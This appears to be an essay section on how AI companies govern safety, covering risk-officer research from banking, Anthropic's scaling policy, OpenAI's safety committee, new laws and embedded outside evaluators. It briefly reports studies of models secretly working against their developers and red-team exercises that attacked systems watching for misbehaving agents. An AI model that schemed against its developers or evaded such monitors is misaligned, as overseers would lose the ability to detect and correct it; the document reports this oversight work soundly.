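*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli 2012), published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013, tested whether the standing of a bank's risk staff made a difference. For an earlier version, the two economists collected information by hand on how the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies organised risk management, and combined it into a Risk Management Index.

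A bank scored higher on the index if it had a chief risk officer who was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid people and was paid a large share of what the chief executive earned. The score also depended on whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with banking experience and on how often the committee met.

One of the outcomes was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 days out of 250. If the shares fell by an average of 4% on those days, the bank's tail risk was 4%.

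Banks with a higher index before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, and better profits and share returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year was associated with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets the next year.

This is some of the best evidence that a risk officer's status matters, but it does not prove that the officer caused the difference. A cautious board might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid bad loans, in which case having fewer bad loans would explain the result. The comparison with AI is also limited. Share prices give a daily measure of how risky investors think a bank is, but no such measure exists for the chance that a model helps someone make a weapon. Much of a bank's loss falls on its own shareholders, so its executives have a reason to listen, but the victims of a dangerous model may have no connection with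 the company. Banks also have decades of data on bad loans.

### Anthropic's responsible scaling officer

Anthropic's "responsible scaling officer", its equivalent of a chief risk officer, has high standing but little independence. The officer carries out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs catastrophic risks from its models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer, took over the post from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, in October 2024, according to AI Productivity. NeuronFeed's profile *Jared Kaplan* still listed him in the post in mid-2026, and Anthropic appears not to have announced a successor.

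Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the officer power to approve decisions to develop or release a model, review major contracts, interpret the policy and ensure that the work has enough resources. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its specialists write the report and separate internal reviewers criticise it, then Kaplan and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The Trust helps choose the directors, and its members have no financial stake in Anthropic.

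Going ahead requires approval from the board and the Trust only when the case for it depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. It makes sense to require extra approval for that argument, since any company in a race could use it.

Kaplan belongs to both the first and second of the three lines. There is a good case for this, because he understands the evidence and, unlike most of the ethics staff in the interview studies, doesn't have to persuade product managers to listen to him. But he may have to tell his own researchers that their model isn't ready, and he has a founder's interest in the company's success. As some protection against this, the policy lets regular staff read the unredacted risk reports and requires that at least one director receive any employee's report of a breach by the officer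 himself. Meta's framework has no equivalent rule for complaints about its chief AI officer.

The rewrite of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed the standard Kaplan applies. The first version defined levels of ability and the protections each required, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Under the new version it promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

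- Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- All the competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic cannot match them.

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if careful companies pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace. It has since made clearer that it can still pause whenever it sees fit. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone involved in the change, says that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that people had wrongly come to see it as a binding promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

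Under the old policy, staff who wanted to object could point to a missing protection that the company had said it would have. Now they must convince Kaplan and Amodei that an argument isn't strong enough, so the independence of those two people matters more than it did.

To compensate, the rewrite gave outsiders a larger role. Reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic read a nearly complete risk report and publish their opinion of it, although the policy requires this only for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models. In April, Anthropic (2026) gave the Trust the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewer. In May, METR (2026) examined the February report's section on AI that automates research and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey of how people used the model, which had a small sample and overly coarse questions.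 An employee might have found it hard to say this publicly about a report the chief science officer had approved. However, the policy does not require Anthropic to stop when a reviewer disagrees.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024, the month it dissolved its Superalignment team, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee of directors that included Sam Altman. Altman left the committee in September 2024, and OpenAI made it independent under Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The company said the committee could delay a release until its safety concerns were addressed. When OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments that preserved the committee's authority, including its power to halt a release.

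On paper, this is stronger than Anthropic's arrangement, in which the board usually learns of a decision after Kaplan and Amodei have made it. But the committee can act only if someone tells it about a problem in time. OpenAI's safety staff report to a research executive, so an objection may pass through several managers before it reaches Kolter. There is also no public sign that the committee had a say in the reorganisation behind the dispute over the Preparedness team.

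There appears to be no public case of the committee blocking a release that executives wanted. The committee may be weak, or executives may withdraw models they expect it to reject. OpenAI's public explanation for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't settle the question.

### What outside rules require

| Rule | Start | What it asks of a company's structure |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework that covers internal governance, and protect certain staff who report risks |
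| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published July 2025; the Commission could enforce the underlying law from 2 August 2026 | Assign responsibility for severe risks at several levels, with enough people, money and computing power |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026, with no legal force | Monitor models and work with an outside auditor or evaluator |

None of these rules forbids a company to break up or move a team.

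California's SB 53 was the first US law to regulate developers of the most advanced models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents as part of their job. If they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, they can report this to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally, and must keep company directors informed.

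The law could therefore help one person whose employer dissolved a team to punish her for a report, but it would not restore the team. Its threshold is also high, since SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Someone who reported bias in job advertisements, or a researcher in Timnit Gebru's position, would have to rely on other laws. The most useful provision for outsiders may be the duty to publish material changes to the safety framework and the reasons for them, which could reveal some reorganisations.

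The EU code covers a company's structure in more detail. Its safety chapter separates oversight by directors, ownership of risk by the managers who create it, monitoring by another executive and independent assurance, much as the three lines do. A company can show that it has met this commitment by choosing a monitoring executive who does not also run research or product development. Kaplan's two posts at Anthropic fit awkwardly with that, though the company could give the monitoring to somebody else. A signatory that left nobody in charge of monitoring would break its commitment, but it could still move or rename a team. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed, while Meta refused but must still meet the AI Act's own requirements.

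The accord is the weakest of the three. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, and that it signalled there would be no government regulation for now. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has cited the accord as a reason for admitting outside assessors, so it may have had some effect.

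A court could go further than any of them. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under public nuisance and unfair competition law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed an internal culture that put growth above safety, and he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its business practices and give up the profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The judge could in principle use such an order to specify who must supervise dangerous tests. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

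### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly the access of an employee, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compared the idea with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks. The comparison is imperfect, as Anthropic admits, because a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away.

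Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consultancy that it pays for the work and with which it already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

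The agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, is much stronger. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions, to which METR can publicly object, but it cannot veto METR's findings. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, so METR seems to have won better terms. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, still needs approval to publish.

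In October, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the three shared. But the firings may still weaken outside evaluation, because evaluators depend on staff who will talk to them, and Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

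On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- **Apollo Research** will send six people for four months to study whether models secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- **Transluce** has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that are only in internal use.
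- **Goodfire** will examine the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

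These are serious projects by capable organisations, but they fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's published terms support much of the criticism. OpenAI answered that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved.

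None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety promises. They would probably not hear of an objection like the one in the invented example unless it concerned their subject. METR's staff at Anthropic might hear of one, because Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague.

### Whether independence cuts a team off

A team can become so independent that it no longer understands what it is judging. Developers change a model constantly during training, and a tester in another division may hear about a change too late to test it. Engineers may also stop mentioning small doubts to someone who reports to the board. The DeepMind staff who objected to their transfer feared losing this knowledge of the work.

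The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows a drawback of using investigators from outside the company. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit had a total of six days at OpenAI, and so much material to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong or missed important details.

Testers' independence arguably depends on who appoints, pays and can dismiss them, so they can keep it while working beside the engineers. METR's staff work in Anthropic's offices but remain METR employees. A company could similarly place its own safety staff with the model team and have a board committee set their budget and their leader's pay. Close access has also produced results. METR (2026) lists two three-week exercises, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October, in which visiting testers attacked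 the systems that watch for misbehaving agents and found new weaknesses.

Testers who share an office with developers for years may still come to share their assumptions. Bank supervisors move resident examiners to a different bank every few years for this reason. AI companies could likewise rotate testers between companies, but few people are qualified for the work, and a company may be reluctant to admit someone who has just spent two years inside a competitor.
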